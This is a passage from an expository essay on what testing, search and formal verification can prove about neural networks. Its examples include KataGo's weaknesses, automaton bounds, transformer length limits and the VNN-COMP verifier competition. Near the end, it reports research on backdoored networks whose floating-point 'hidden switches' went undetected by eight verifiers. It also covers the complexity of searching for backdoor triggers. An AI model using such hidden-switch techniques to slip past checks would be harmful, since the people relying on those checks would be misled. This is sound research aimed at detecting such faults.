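The prior also depends on the kind of gap. Wang and colleagues note that KataGo must have weak spots, because perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go. The prior for some mistake somewhere is therefore close to 1, and no failed search will change it much. The prior for a blunder that a competent human would avoid is lower, and we can learn more about it from a search.

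### Does fixing one gap make others less likely?

Finding a gap is evidence that the training method leaves gaps, even if that gap is then fixed. Suppose a training method is equally likely to be careless or careful. A careless method leaves each possible gap with probability 50%, and a careful one with probability 5%, independently of the other gaps. Before any search, the probability of any particular gap is 27.5%. If we check for one gap and find it, the probability that the method was careless rises from 50% to 91%, and the probability of any other particular gap rises to 46%. Patching only the first gap leaves that probability at 46%.

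KataGo's history looks more like this than like steady progress towards having no gaps. Wang and colleagues list several weaknesses that its developer had already dealt with one at a time. One was misreading ladders, which are chases that run diagonally across the board and can depend on a stone at the far end. Beginners learn ladders early, but Go networks often misread them, so KataGo gets the answer from a hand-written program. The developer also added many variations of an especially complicated opening to the training. Neither fix helped with rings. Wang and colleagues added a rule against passing too early, but it introduced a new vulnerability.

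They also built a position by hand in which Black can always win by connecting separate groups. If White plays between two of them, Black joins those two. Otherwise, Black joins any pair. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time.

A patch can make other gaps less likely if it removes a cause they share. To find out whether it has, we can leave some related cases out of the retraining and test the network on them afterwards. We could retrain the adding network on long ripples that start from a units sum of 10 to 14, and then test it on those that start from 15 to 18. If it gets the second group right, it has probably learned more than the examples we gave it.

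## When can a limited set of tests settle every input?

If we know enough about what a network could be computing, a finite list of tests can prove claim B, that the network's output is correct for every input, even when inputs can be any length.

Without such knowledge, no finite list of tests is enough. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) point out in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that if the longest test has N symbols, a machine can follow the specification for the first N symbols and then deviate from it.

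### Machines with few states

A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, and its only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. Its current state and the next symbol determine its next state. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if it is in one of them after reading the whole string.

For example, an automaton with five states can accept exactly those strings of 0s and 1s in which the number of 1s leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. It has one state for each remainder. A 1 moves it to the state for the next remainder, a 0 leaves it in the same state, and only the state for remainder 4 accepts.

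Suppose this is the specification and we know that the network under test behaves as some automaton with at most 10 states. A result that goes back to Edward Moore's work in the 1950s then limits the length of the shortest string that exposes an error. If two automata with n and m states differ on any string, they differ on one of length at most n + m − 2. Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues note in *Remarks on Separating Words* (2011) that no smaller bound holds in general.

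Here the bound is 5 + 10 − 2 = 13. There are 2¹⁴ − 1 = 16,383 strings of up to 13 symbols, including the empty string. If the network gets all of them right, it is right on every string of every length.

The proof, which *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) gives in full, begins by pooling the n + m states of both automata:

1. Sort the states into two groups, accepting and rejecting.
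2. If some symbol takes two states in the same group to different groups, split them up. Repeat this in rounds. After k rounds, two states are in the same group exactly when no string of up to k symbols tells them apart.
3. Stop when a round splits nothing. Later rounds would apply the same rule to the same groups, so they would split nothing either.

The pool starts with two groups and never has more than n + m, so at most n + m − 2 rounds can split a group. If the two starting states are still in the same group at the end, no string of any length separates the automata.

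An error can stay hidden until the longest strings are tested. For example, a ten-state machine might count 1s correctly up to nine and accept at four and nine. On the tenth 1 it should return to the state for zero, but it goes to the state for one. Its count is now one too high, so it accepts after thirteen 1s, when it should reject. Of the 16,383 binary strings with at most thirteen symbols, it gets only the string of thirteen 1s wrong.

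The guarantee also depends on the limit of 10 states. A machine with 11 states can count 1s up to ten, then start again from zero, and accept at four and nine. It passes all 16,383 tests and first fails on a string of fourteen 1s.

### Choosing fewer tests

Trying every string soon becomes impossible. With a limit of 100 states instead of 10, the tests would have to include all of the roughly 2 × 10³¹ strings of up to 103 symbols. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, showed how to get the same guarantee from a much smaller set. Each test has three parts. The first takes the known automaton through one of its transitions. The second is a string of a certain length, and the tests cover every such string in case the other machine has extra states. The third tells the known automaton's states apart.

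For the counter of 1s, six openings cover all ten transitions: 0, 10, 110, 1110, 11110 and 11111. The limit of 10 states allows five extra states, so we follow each opening with all 32 strings of five symbols. Every test ends with 111, because we can tell which remainder the automaton started from by when it accepts. If we can see the network's answer after every symbol, this takes 6 × 32 = 192 tests, while covering all strings of up to 13 symbols would take 8,192.

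The saving matters less as the number of possible extra states grows. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), the number of tests grows in proportion to n²sᵉ⁺¹, where n is the number of states in the specification, s is the number of input symbols and e is the number of extra states. With two input symbols, each extra state doubles the number of tests. Moore's example of a combination lock shows why. A lock that opens only after one sequence of 20 binary digits needs about 20 states, but someone who doesn't know the sequence may have to try about a million sequences.

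### Where does the limit come from?

Chow tested known designs against informal specifications. He had to estimate how many states a correct version would have, and wrote that "human judgment must be used". In his three worked examples, he assumed that the correct version had as many states as the design. One example, a process controller with five states, needed 48 tests. They exposed a subtle error that could be missed by tests that followed every transition, or even every pair of successive transitions.

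Vaandrager and Melse think there is usually no sensible way to justify a small limit on the number of states in a machine that nobody can look inside, because one more yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states. They propose assuming instead that we can reach every state of the machine by taking one of the known routes to the specification's states and then adding at most k symbols. The number of extra states such a machine can have grows exponentially with k. They proved that several existing methods, including Chow's, catch every fault in machines that meet this assumption.

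The assumption is more realistic for ordinary software, but a network could easily break it. Adding two binary numbers from right to left takes only two states, one with a carry and one without. Many of Price and colleagues' Neural GPU adders lost carries that had to travel more than about 20 places. An automaton with that fault would need about 20 extra states to track how far the carry had traveled, and it would reach the last one only after about 20 further symbols. Assuming that k was 2 or 3 would have ruled out this fault before testing.

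### Extracting an automaton from a network

A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers after each symbol. A computer stores each number with finitely many bits, so the network is a finite automaton. But 50 numbers of 32 bits allow up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰ states, which is too large a limit to be useful. The network may still behave like a much smaller automaton. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) tried to find such an automaton.

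Weiss and colleagues used L*, an algorithm by Dana Angluin that builds an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether the network accepts a given string, which they could answer by running the network. The second is whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on every string, which they could only approximate. To do so, they divided the network's possible lists of numbers into regions and treated each region as a single state. This gave them a second, rough automaton to compare with the one from L*. When the two disagreed about a string, they ran the network on it. If the L* automaton was wrong, L* used the string to improve it. If the rough automaton was wrong, they divided one of its regions further.

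The method worked well on small tasks. It recovered the right automaton in under two seconds from each of seven networks that had learned standard test languages whose automata have at most five states. Another set of experiments used 54 networks trained on randomly generated automata. With a limit of 30 seconds per extraction, 36 of the 54 extractions ended with an automaton equivalent to the target.

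The method also found counterexamples in networks with perfect test scores, cases that Weiss and colleagues called "annoyingly frequent". One network trained to recognise simple email addresses correctly classified all of its 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The method found that it also accepted 25.net and 2hs.net, which have no @ sign, and took less than four seconds to find each one. Random sampling, used in place of the comparison of automata, found none of these errors in 400 seconds. Another network had a perfect score on about 44,600 training strings with balanced or unbalanced parentheses, but the method found an unbalanced string that it accepted.

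These results are good evidence that a search guided by a network's internal activity can be much more powerful than random testing. They don't supply the missing limit on the number of states. The L* automaton and the rough one can agree with each other while the network differs from both, and one of the 54 extractions stopped at a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly. The email network was too complicated for the extraction to finish in the time allowed. After about three minutes, L* had built an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance.

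Each state that L* adds reflects a difference in how the network answers some strings. An extracted automaton with 134 states therefore shows that the network has at least 134 distinguishable states, but it doesn't provide the upper limit that Moore's bound requires. Researchers who use L* on other black boxes often check the proposed automaton with a set of tests like Chow's, according to *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026). Passing those tests guarantees that the automaton is correct only if the black box has no more states than the researchers assumed.

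### Checking a network against itself

Some tasks have so much mathematical structure that we can learn a lot from tests while knowing nothing about the network's design. Suppose a network reads 20 bits and should say whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd, as a player must do for each column in Nim. Functions of this kind, one for each choice of positions, are called linear. Write x ⊕ y for the string that has a 1 wherever x and y differ. A function f is linear exactly when, for every x and y:

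f(x ⊕ y) = f(x) ⊕ f(y)

In 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld turned this equation into a test. We draw x and y at random, run the network on x, y and x ⊕ y, and check whether its three answers satisfy the equation. We don't need to know the right answers. A later analysis by Mihir Bellare and colleagues implies that if the network differs from every linear function on at least a fraction ε of the inputs, each check fails with probability at least ε. If it differs from every linear function on at least 1% of inputs, its chance of passing 300 checks is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

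The proof compares the network with every linear function. For each linear function L, let a(L) be the share of inputs on which the network agrees with L, minus the share on which it disagrees. Fourier analysis shows that the squares of all the a(L) add up to 1, and that the network passes a check with probability ½ + ½ Σ a(L)³. The sum of the cubes is at most the largest a(L) times the sum of the squares, so it is at most the largest a(L). If the network differs from every L on at least a fraction ε of inputs, every a(L) is at most 1 − 2ε. The probability of passing is then at most ½ + ½(1 − 2ε) = 1 − ε.

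If the network passed 300 ordinary random tests, the rule of three would also put a 95% upper confidence bound of 1% on its error rate, but someone would have to supply the 300 right answers. The linearity test needs no right answers, but its conclusion is weaker. It can show only that the network is close to some linear function, so a network that exactly computes a linear function of the wrong positions would also pass every check.

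We can also use the same equation to correct the network's errors. Suppose the network agrees with the right linear function on at least 99% of inputs. To find the answer for a particular string x, we draw a random string r, run the network on r and x ⊕ r, and compute f(r) ⊕ f(x ⊕ r). Taken separately, each of these two strings is equally likely to be any of the 1,048,576 possible inputs. The network is therefore wrong on each with a probability of at most 1%, so both answers are right at least 98% of the time. If we repeat this with 11 random strings, the majority answer is wrong less than once in 30 million times. This is true for every x, including those the network gets wrong.

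We can then identify the linear function the network is close to by computing the corrected answers for the 20 strings that contain a single 1. If all 20 match the specification, the corrected device is reliable on the whole domain.

But that device is the network together with the program that queries it. The network alone may still be wrong on more than 10,000 inputs, so claim B is false of the network. The repair also doesn't support claim C, because it would work equally well on a lookup table with 1% of its rows corrupted.

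The repair works only because each question is equally likely to be any input in the domain. Rewording 457 + 543 as other sums with the same total, such as 458 + 542, and taking a majority vote would not correct the adding network. The ripple gap contains 900 of the 999 pairs that add up to 1,000, so the majority answer would still be wrong.

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld found suitable equations for several numerical tasks. The correcting program for multiplication, for example, only needs to add and subtract. Nobody knows of such an equation for choosing a good move in Go or for most other tasks people give neural networks.

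### From short strings to all strings

Theorists have tried to derive a length limit from a transformer's design such that, if the transformer answers correctly on all strings up to that length, it will answer correctly at every length.

Experiments have not given a simple rule for how far a model generalizes beyond the lengths it was trained on. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones. Yet training on 30-digit numbers could be enough for adding 60-digit ones.

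An early guarantee, by Huang and colleagues, covers tasks that can be solved by a program in C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting how often something has occurred so far in a string. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), the guarantee assumes an idealised learning procedure and describes what happens in the limit as the training strings get longer. It implies that some sufficient length exists but doesn't specify it, so we can't use it to determine whether a network that has passed every test up to length 100 has passed enough of them. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gave the first numerical bounds, for restricted transformers with one or two layers.

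Yang and colleagues then proved that no algorithm can compute such a bound for C-RASP programs in general, or for the corresponding transformers with two or more layers. Their proof converts any system of equations such as xy = z, with whole-number unknowns, into a program that accepts some string if and only if the system has a solution. The counts of certain symbols in that string are the values of the unknowns.

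Suppose a program accepts a string exactly when it encodes an integer solution to a given polynomial equation. This program differs from one that rejects everything only if the equation has a solution. If we could compute a length by which any two different programs must disagree, we could try all strings up to that length and find out whether the equation has a solution. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can do this for every polynomial equation, so we can't compute such a length in general.

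This result concerns transformers whose attention, the step that combines information from earlier positions, uses more precision for longer inputs. If every calculation has a fixed precision, as on real hardware, a bound does exist, but Yang and colleagues show that it is exponential in the size of the transformer. Their example is a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision that accepts only strings with at least 2ᵖ copies of the letter a. With 16 bits, no string shorter than 65,536 letters can distinguish it from a network that rejects everything. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports a polynomial bound when strings are measured in a compressed form, but the number of examples needed is still exponential.

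### A limit that follows from the design

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives an explicit length C for transformers with fixed precision. If a network and a target of this kind agree on every string of up to C symbols, they agree on all strings.

The argument resembles Moore's. A transformer only adds to its record of the string as it reads, so with fixed precision it behaves like an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. Henry and colleagues combine the network and the target into one such automaton, which enters a special state if their outputs ever differ. We can delete any symbol that doesn't change the automaton's state, and its route will stay the same. So if any string reaches the special state, some string no longer than the longest route does too, and C is an upper limit on the length of that route.

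C depends only on the sizes of the two transformers, their precision and the number of symbols in the alphabet, so nobody has to guess it. But such a transformer must be able to compute the target. This excludes the counter of 1s, which cycles through the same five states. It also excludes adding numbers of any length column by column, because the carry can appear and disappear any number of times. The basic theorem also doesn't cover positional encodings, the usual way to give a transformer each symbol's position in the string.

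The bound is also far too large to use. C is the smaller of two quantities. One includes Vᵈ⁺¹, where V is how many values a stored number can take and d is how many numbers each unit of attention handles. With 8-bit numbers and d = 64, this is more than 10¹⁵⁶. The other doesn't include that power but contains a large constant that depends on V. Henry and colleagues acknowledge they can't yet give realistic numbers for particular tasks and models.

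They also prove a version for claim A that does not require testing every string. If the network and the target disagree on at most a fraction ε of random strings up to a certain length, they disagree on less than 3ε of random strings up to any greater length. The required length is roughly C times the number of symbols in the alphabet, plus a term that grows as ε shrinks.

One of their experimental tasks shows why length matters. The network must say whether a word contains all 15 letters of an alphabet. No word of 14 letters or fewer can, so a network that always answers "no" would pass every possible test up to that length. About three in a million random 15-letter words contain all 15 letters, compared with 92% of random 75-letter words.

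Henry and colleagues trained transformers in the ordinary way on this task and two others, kept only those with perfect training scores, and tested them on words up to five times longer. For the same amount of training text, fewer, longer words often gave much better results than many short ones. More complex targets required more and longer words, as the theory predicts. Network size had little effect, even though C grows with it, so the lengths that are enough in practice may be much shorter than the lengths anyone can prove are enough.

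## What does checking every input establish?

If a domain is small enough, we can run the network on every input, which for the adding network means one million sums. Enumeration has a power of 1 for every kind of gap in the domain, even one corrupted row in a table. If it finds no counterexample, claim B is true whatever the prior was, provided that the checker is right and the network always gives the same answer to the same input.

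The number of inputs can grow very quickly as each input gets longer. Addition modulo 113, which keeps the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, has 113 × 113 = 12,769 input pairs. A network that finds the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63 has 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. With ten numbers there are 64¹⁰, or about 10¹⁸. At a million inputs per second, checking the four-number task takes 17 seconds and the ten-number task about 36,500 years. If the network's design guaranteed that the order of the ten numbers never affected its answer, only about 6 × 10¹¹ lists would remain, which would take about a week. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of largest-number task to develop proofs shorter than checking every input.

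### All pairs and unseen pairs

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs, or about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the unseen pairs, as it would if it had memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

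We can tell from the average loss that their main network ended up with no errors on the unseen pairs. The loss on a pair is −ln q, where q is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. If the network prefers a wrong answer, q is at most 1/2, so the loss is at least 0.69. The average over roughly 8,940 unseen pairs was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the total was only about 0.002, far less than a single error would add.

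Together with the perfect score on the training pairs, this establishes claim B for the whole domain. A perfect score on all 12,769 pairs would establish claim B just as well if the network had trained on every pair, but then the network could have stored the answers in something like a lookup table.

Only the unseen pairs bear on claim C. A network that stored its training pairs and guessed the rest would get fewer than 1% of the unseen pairs right. If it also treated a + b and b + a alike, it would get about 30% right, because it would have seen that share of them in reverse order during training. A perfect score on unseen pairs therefore means the network uses something the pairs have in common, though it could still do so through a large collection of local rules.

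To find out what it uses, Nanda and colleagues examined the network's parameters and internal activity. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle and combines the angles of a and b. It then gives each possible answer c a score of roughly this form, with a weight for each term:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

Every term equals 1 when c is the right answer. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is 8 too high would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. With all five terms weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores only 1.4.

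A formula of this kind accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing the scores with the formula's values lowered the loss. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance, while removing the others improved it slightly. These findings are much stronger evidence for claim C than the test results alone.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which networks trained with different settings learned qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition. If two such networks get all 12,769 pairs right, checking every pair can't distinguish their mechanisms.

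### When the inputs are continuous

Many networks take measurements such as speed, which vary continuously, so their possible inputs can't all be listed. If a computer stores each of five measurements in 32 bits, the number of combinations is finite, but at 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, there are too many to check one by one. A solver can still cover them all by reasoning about whole regions of inputs at once.

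Many networks consist largely of units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If we know which case applies to each ReLU, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can determine whether any input in the region breaks a linear specification. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, so solvers try to check many at once.

Take a tiny network that computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, with the specification that y must never exceed 1.5. A solver can proceed as follows:

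1. It bounds the output. Each ReLU gives between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This is above 1.5, but it may be a false alarm, because the bound ignores the fact that the two ReLUs can't both output 1 for the same x.
2. It splits the problem on the sign of x. If x is positive or zero, the second ReLU gives 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first ReLU gives 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1.
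3. Both halves satisfy the specification, so the solver has proved it for infinitely many inputs.

If the specification had been that y must never exceed 0.8, the solver would have found a counterexample, x = 1, in the first half. In a larger network, the solver may run out of time while it is still splitting, which leaves claim B undecided.

Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* that testing tries one input at a time and can never exhaust a continuous domain, whereas the solver has only finitely many sub-problems. Their solver starts with the sub-problems that look most likely to contain a counterexample, which made it up to 80 times faster. The speedup was largest when the specification was false. If the specification is true, the solver has to settle every sub-problem, so the order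 matters much less.

### From 300 ReLUs to 138 million parameters

In 2017, tools built to verify neural networks could handle only very small ones, such as a network with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) then verified properties of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. The networks were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone whether to turn to avoid another aircraft. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so trying every combination would mean about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Reluplex considers a ReLU's two states separately only when it has to, and it could ignore many of the ReLUs.

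Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do if it is close and on a collision course. These guarantees are important but cover only part of what the system should do. A network could satisfy both and still recommend a poor turn in a situation that neither covers.

Researchers now compare such tools in an annual competition. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition included 13 tools, and its networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Its main track had 3,373 problems. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved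 the specification in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182, which left about 6% unsolved.

The largest network, which classifies photographs, is less of a success than its size suggests. Each of the competition's 18 problems for it was about altered versions of one photograph, and some allowed changes to only a single pixel. A proof about one photograph does not cover any other. One set of problems required a property to hold for every possible state of a control system, but its networks had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. The image-recognising transformers had about 70,000 parameters, and their designers had made them shallow and narrow to give solvers a chance.

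The tools also make mistakes. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool, one from the winner and none from the runner-up, vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent. However, the organisers usually don't know the right answer. When two tools disagree, the organisers reject the claimed proof only if the other tool supplies a valid counterexample. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample, so a clean record is partly the result of other tools' failed searches.

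One set of problems avoids this difficulty because it consists of 100 logic puzzles with known answers, converted into networks. These test the solvers much as planted gaps test a search. The organisers' long-term goal is for every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

### Closing in from both sides

A solver that times out on some inputs can still bound the share of inputs for which a property holds. Ladner and colleagues report results on 10,000 test images for each of the image classifiers behind one 2026 competition problem set. One classifier labelled 83.5% of the images correctly. For 66.0% of all the images, the label was correct and α,β-CROWN proved that no change of up to 2/255 in each pixel value could alter it. The solver timed out on another 6.6%, so the true share of images with correct labels that no such change can alter is between 66.0% and 72.6%. For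 a wider version of the network, 14.3% of the images timed out, and the range is 60.3% to 74.6%.

Search and verification can bound a quantity in the same way. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied networks trained to imitate part of a language model in a more readable form. They examined how far an imitation can depart from the original when someone replaces words in a sentence with synonyms. Let δ* be the largest difference between the imitation and the original over a stated region of inputs around the sentence.

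An attack searches the region for an input with a large difference. If it finds a difference of 0.6, then δ* is at least 0.6. If a verifier proves that no input in the region has a difference above 0.9, then δ* is at most 0.9. If the specification allows differences of up to 1, this proof shows that the specification is true. If the verifier could only prove a limit of 1.4, the specification might be true or false. An attack that found a difference of 1.1 would show that it is false, but failed attacks would not lower the limit of 1.4.

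Having both bounds also helps to interpret a trend. Ladner and Althoff found that the limits they could prove for GPT-2, an early language model, got worse in its later layers. The differences that attacks found also grew, so the imitations were less faithful in those layers, and the trend was not just due to a less precise verifier. In one layer, retraining the imitation with the verifier in mind lowered the proved limit by about 90%.

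For some quantities, an attack gives the upper bound on the worst case and a proof gives the lower bound, instead of the other way around. Ladner and Althoff also measured one of these, the number of the 20 most active features in an imitation that stay in the top 20 when the words change. An attack finds a change that leaves few of them there, so the worst case can be no higher than that number. After retraining, they could prove only that at least two or three of the 20 features stay.

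Ladner and Althoff's region contains the lists of numbers that represent the synonyms and every point between them, including many that match no real word. A limit proved for the whole region is valid for the real sentences, but it may be looser than necessary. The verifiers also could not handle the whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff built a separate region for each layer. Linking those proofs into one for the full model would require larger regions, about five times larger in the layer they report.

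### How hard is the general problem?

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone who has a counterexample can confirm it quickly by running the network. But unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can always determine quickly whether one exists.

The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a construction for puzzles made of clauses such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A few ReLUs turn each clause into a unit that gives 1 if the clause is satisfied, and the output is the sum of these units. Fractional inputs never score higher than the whole numbers they round to. With m clauses, the output can reach m only if some assignment satisfies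 them all, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is a standard NP-complete problem. A puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs a network of only 1,201 units besides its inputs.

This result concerns the worst case, and the competition results show that solvers often do much better. Wurm proves that searching for a backdoor, a trigger that makes a network misbehave on all the inputs in question, is one level above ordinary verification in complexity when the trigger comes from a finite set of values. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a manageable number of ordinary checks can't replace that search.

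For transformers that take strings of any length, there may be no algorithm for checking every input. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) studied transformers with two layers of softmax attention, which gives every position in the string some weight. These transformers have no positional encodings and no masking, which would stop a position from using later ones. No algorithm can decide for every such transformer whether it accepts at least one string. As in Yang and colleagues' proof about length limits, the transformer can count letters and check whether the counts solve a polynomial equation. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) notes that the case of a single softmax layer is still open.

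An earlier paper, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, proved a similar result for hardmax attention, which gives weight only to the positions with the highest score. It also identified cases in which an algorithm does exist:

| Transformer | Length of input | Can an algorithm always decide whether it accepts any string? |
|---|---|---|
| Two softmax layers, no positional encodings or masking, exact arithmetic | Unlimited | No |
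| One softmax layer | Unlimited | Unknown |
| Hardmax attention with sufficiently rich positional encodings | Unlimited | No |
| Any transformer that a computer can run | Up to a stated limit | Yes, but it can be very slow |
| Fixed-precision arithmetic | Unlimited | Yes, but it can be very slow |

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) shows that the problem can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer, even with a simpler kind of attention in which each position reads from just one other.

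Language models in actual use have fixed precision and a limit on input length, so the impossibility results don't apply to them. Someone could in principle check every input, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ inputs of 1,000 fragments. The impossibility results also rule out only a method that works for all transformers, so a proof for one particular transformer may still be possible.

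### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most verifiers prove facts about a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round. In ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while the same sum reordered as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The order in which a network adds its numbers can depend on the hardware, the software and the number of inputs it processes at once.

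In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used such sums as hidden switches in a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 32-bit arithmetic but only 0.11% in 64-bit arithmetic, and another did the reverse. A third version, run on a graphics chip, got 98.11% right when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed them one by one.

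Szász and colleagues then tested eight well-known verifiers, and each missed at least two of the backdoors. None caught the switch that depended on a precision different from the verifier's own, or the hardest of three switches that depended on the order of addition. The latter never activated in the eight environments they tried, so missing it had no practical effect there. The precision switch did activate. Running a few ordinary test images in the environment where the network was to be used would have exposed it, so in this case a weak search on the real system would have been better than a proof about an idealised one.

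Checking every input runs the actual network, so it avoids the gap between real and rounded numbers, but only under the conditions of the check. If someone checks all one million sums in batches of ten and then uses the adding network on one sum at a time, the rounding could differ.

These networks were built as traps, but *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) also examines ordinary ones. Its certifier uses exact arithmetic and has been formally proved correct. It certifies an image if the network's top answer leads by more than any change of a stated size could overturn. Murray still found false certificates for three ordinary networks, but only for changes of roughly two millionths or less. At the usual size, 0.3 for handwritten digits, a search among images close to the test images found none, but this failed search does not prove that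 none exist.

Murray then added a million to the value of every unit in the digit network's last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to cancel it. This would make almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit numbers near a million are spaced 1/16 apart, so the rounding errors become large. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. In a similar experiment with small colour photographs, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false.

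Murray solves this by proving a limit on the rounding error and requiring the top answer to lead by that much more. The new certifier rejected every certificate that a counterexample had refuted, and it rejected few valid ones except on the colour photographs. The remedy is practical, but so far it covers only fully connected networks that follow standard rounding rules.

Rounding also affects what counts as a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that broke a specification only within a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same specification could both be correct. In 2026, the organisers required the input to lie exactly within the domain and ran it in one fixed software environment. A tool still got its points if the output broke the specification only with a tolerance of 0.0001, but that result could not overturn another tool's proof.

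### What remains open

A complete check doesn't show how the network handles inputs outside the domain, such as 12,000 + 7 for the adding network. It also doesn't show that the specification is right. Under the definition Murray uses, a network is robust at an image if it gives the same answer for every nearby image. A network that calls every picture a cat is robust at every image by this definition, so researchers usually count only the images that the network also labels correctly.

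The specification may also depend on a wrong model of the world. In one set of problems in the 2026 competition, solvers must check whether a controller keeps a small drone stable. To make this easier, the designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them. If the network is inaccurate, a valid proof of stability may not apply to the real drone.

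Claim C remains open as well, because a table with 12,769 correct rows would pass the same complete check as Nanda and colleagues' network.

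## Does a perfect record need an explanation?

A perfect record does not establish claim C, but it is hard to believe that a network could be right on a vast domain by luck. That thought leads to an argument from a network's record to its mechanism:

1. The network has no counterexample in a vast domain.
2. Without a structural reason, that would be an extraordinary coincidence.
3. Extraordinary coincidences have reasons.
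4. The reason is that the network uses a general algorithm.

A structural reason is a fact about what the network's parameters compute that explains why its outputs are right. Mathematicians reason similarly about unproved conjectures. Some of these conjectures were later proved and others disproved, so they are a useful test of the argument.

### Conjectures that survived long searches

Unless someone has checked every input or proved claim B, the belief that a network has no counterexample rests on a failed search. Very long searches have also failed to find counterexamples to some mathematical conjectures.

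In 1919, George Pólya conjectured that for every whole number n above 1, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). The smallest counterexample is n = 906,150,257, so a search of every n from 2 to 900 million would have found nothing.

That long run of successes had a cause, but the cause did not make the conjecture true. The count leans towards numbers with an odd number of prime factors, by an amount that grows like the square root of how far we have counted, with irregular swings on top. For more than 900 million numbers the lean outweighs the swings, and then an unusually large swing briefly overcomes it.

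Kasteleyn proposed the bunkbed conjecture in 1985. It is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two copies of a graph sit one above the other, like a bunk bed, and vertical posts connect a few points to their twins. Each line in both copies is then deleted with probability one half, but the posts stay. Kasteleyn conjectured that a point on the lower level is at least as likely to stay connected to another lower point as to that point's twin on the upper level. This seems obvious, since a path to the twin also has to climb a post.

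In *The bunkbed conjecture is false*, Gladkov, Pak and Zimin (2025) gave a counterexample with 7,222 points and 14,442 lines. They had earlier searched for one by computer, first testing every connected graph with up to eight points and connected graphs of up to 15 lines from a database. They had then adapted a method in which a neural network proposes graphs and learns from their scores to propose better ones. This method had already disproved five other conjectures about graphs.

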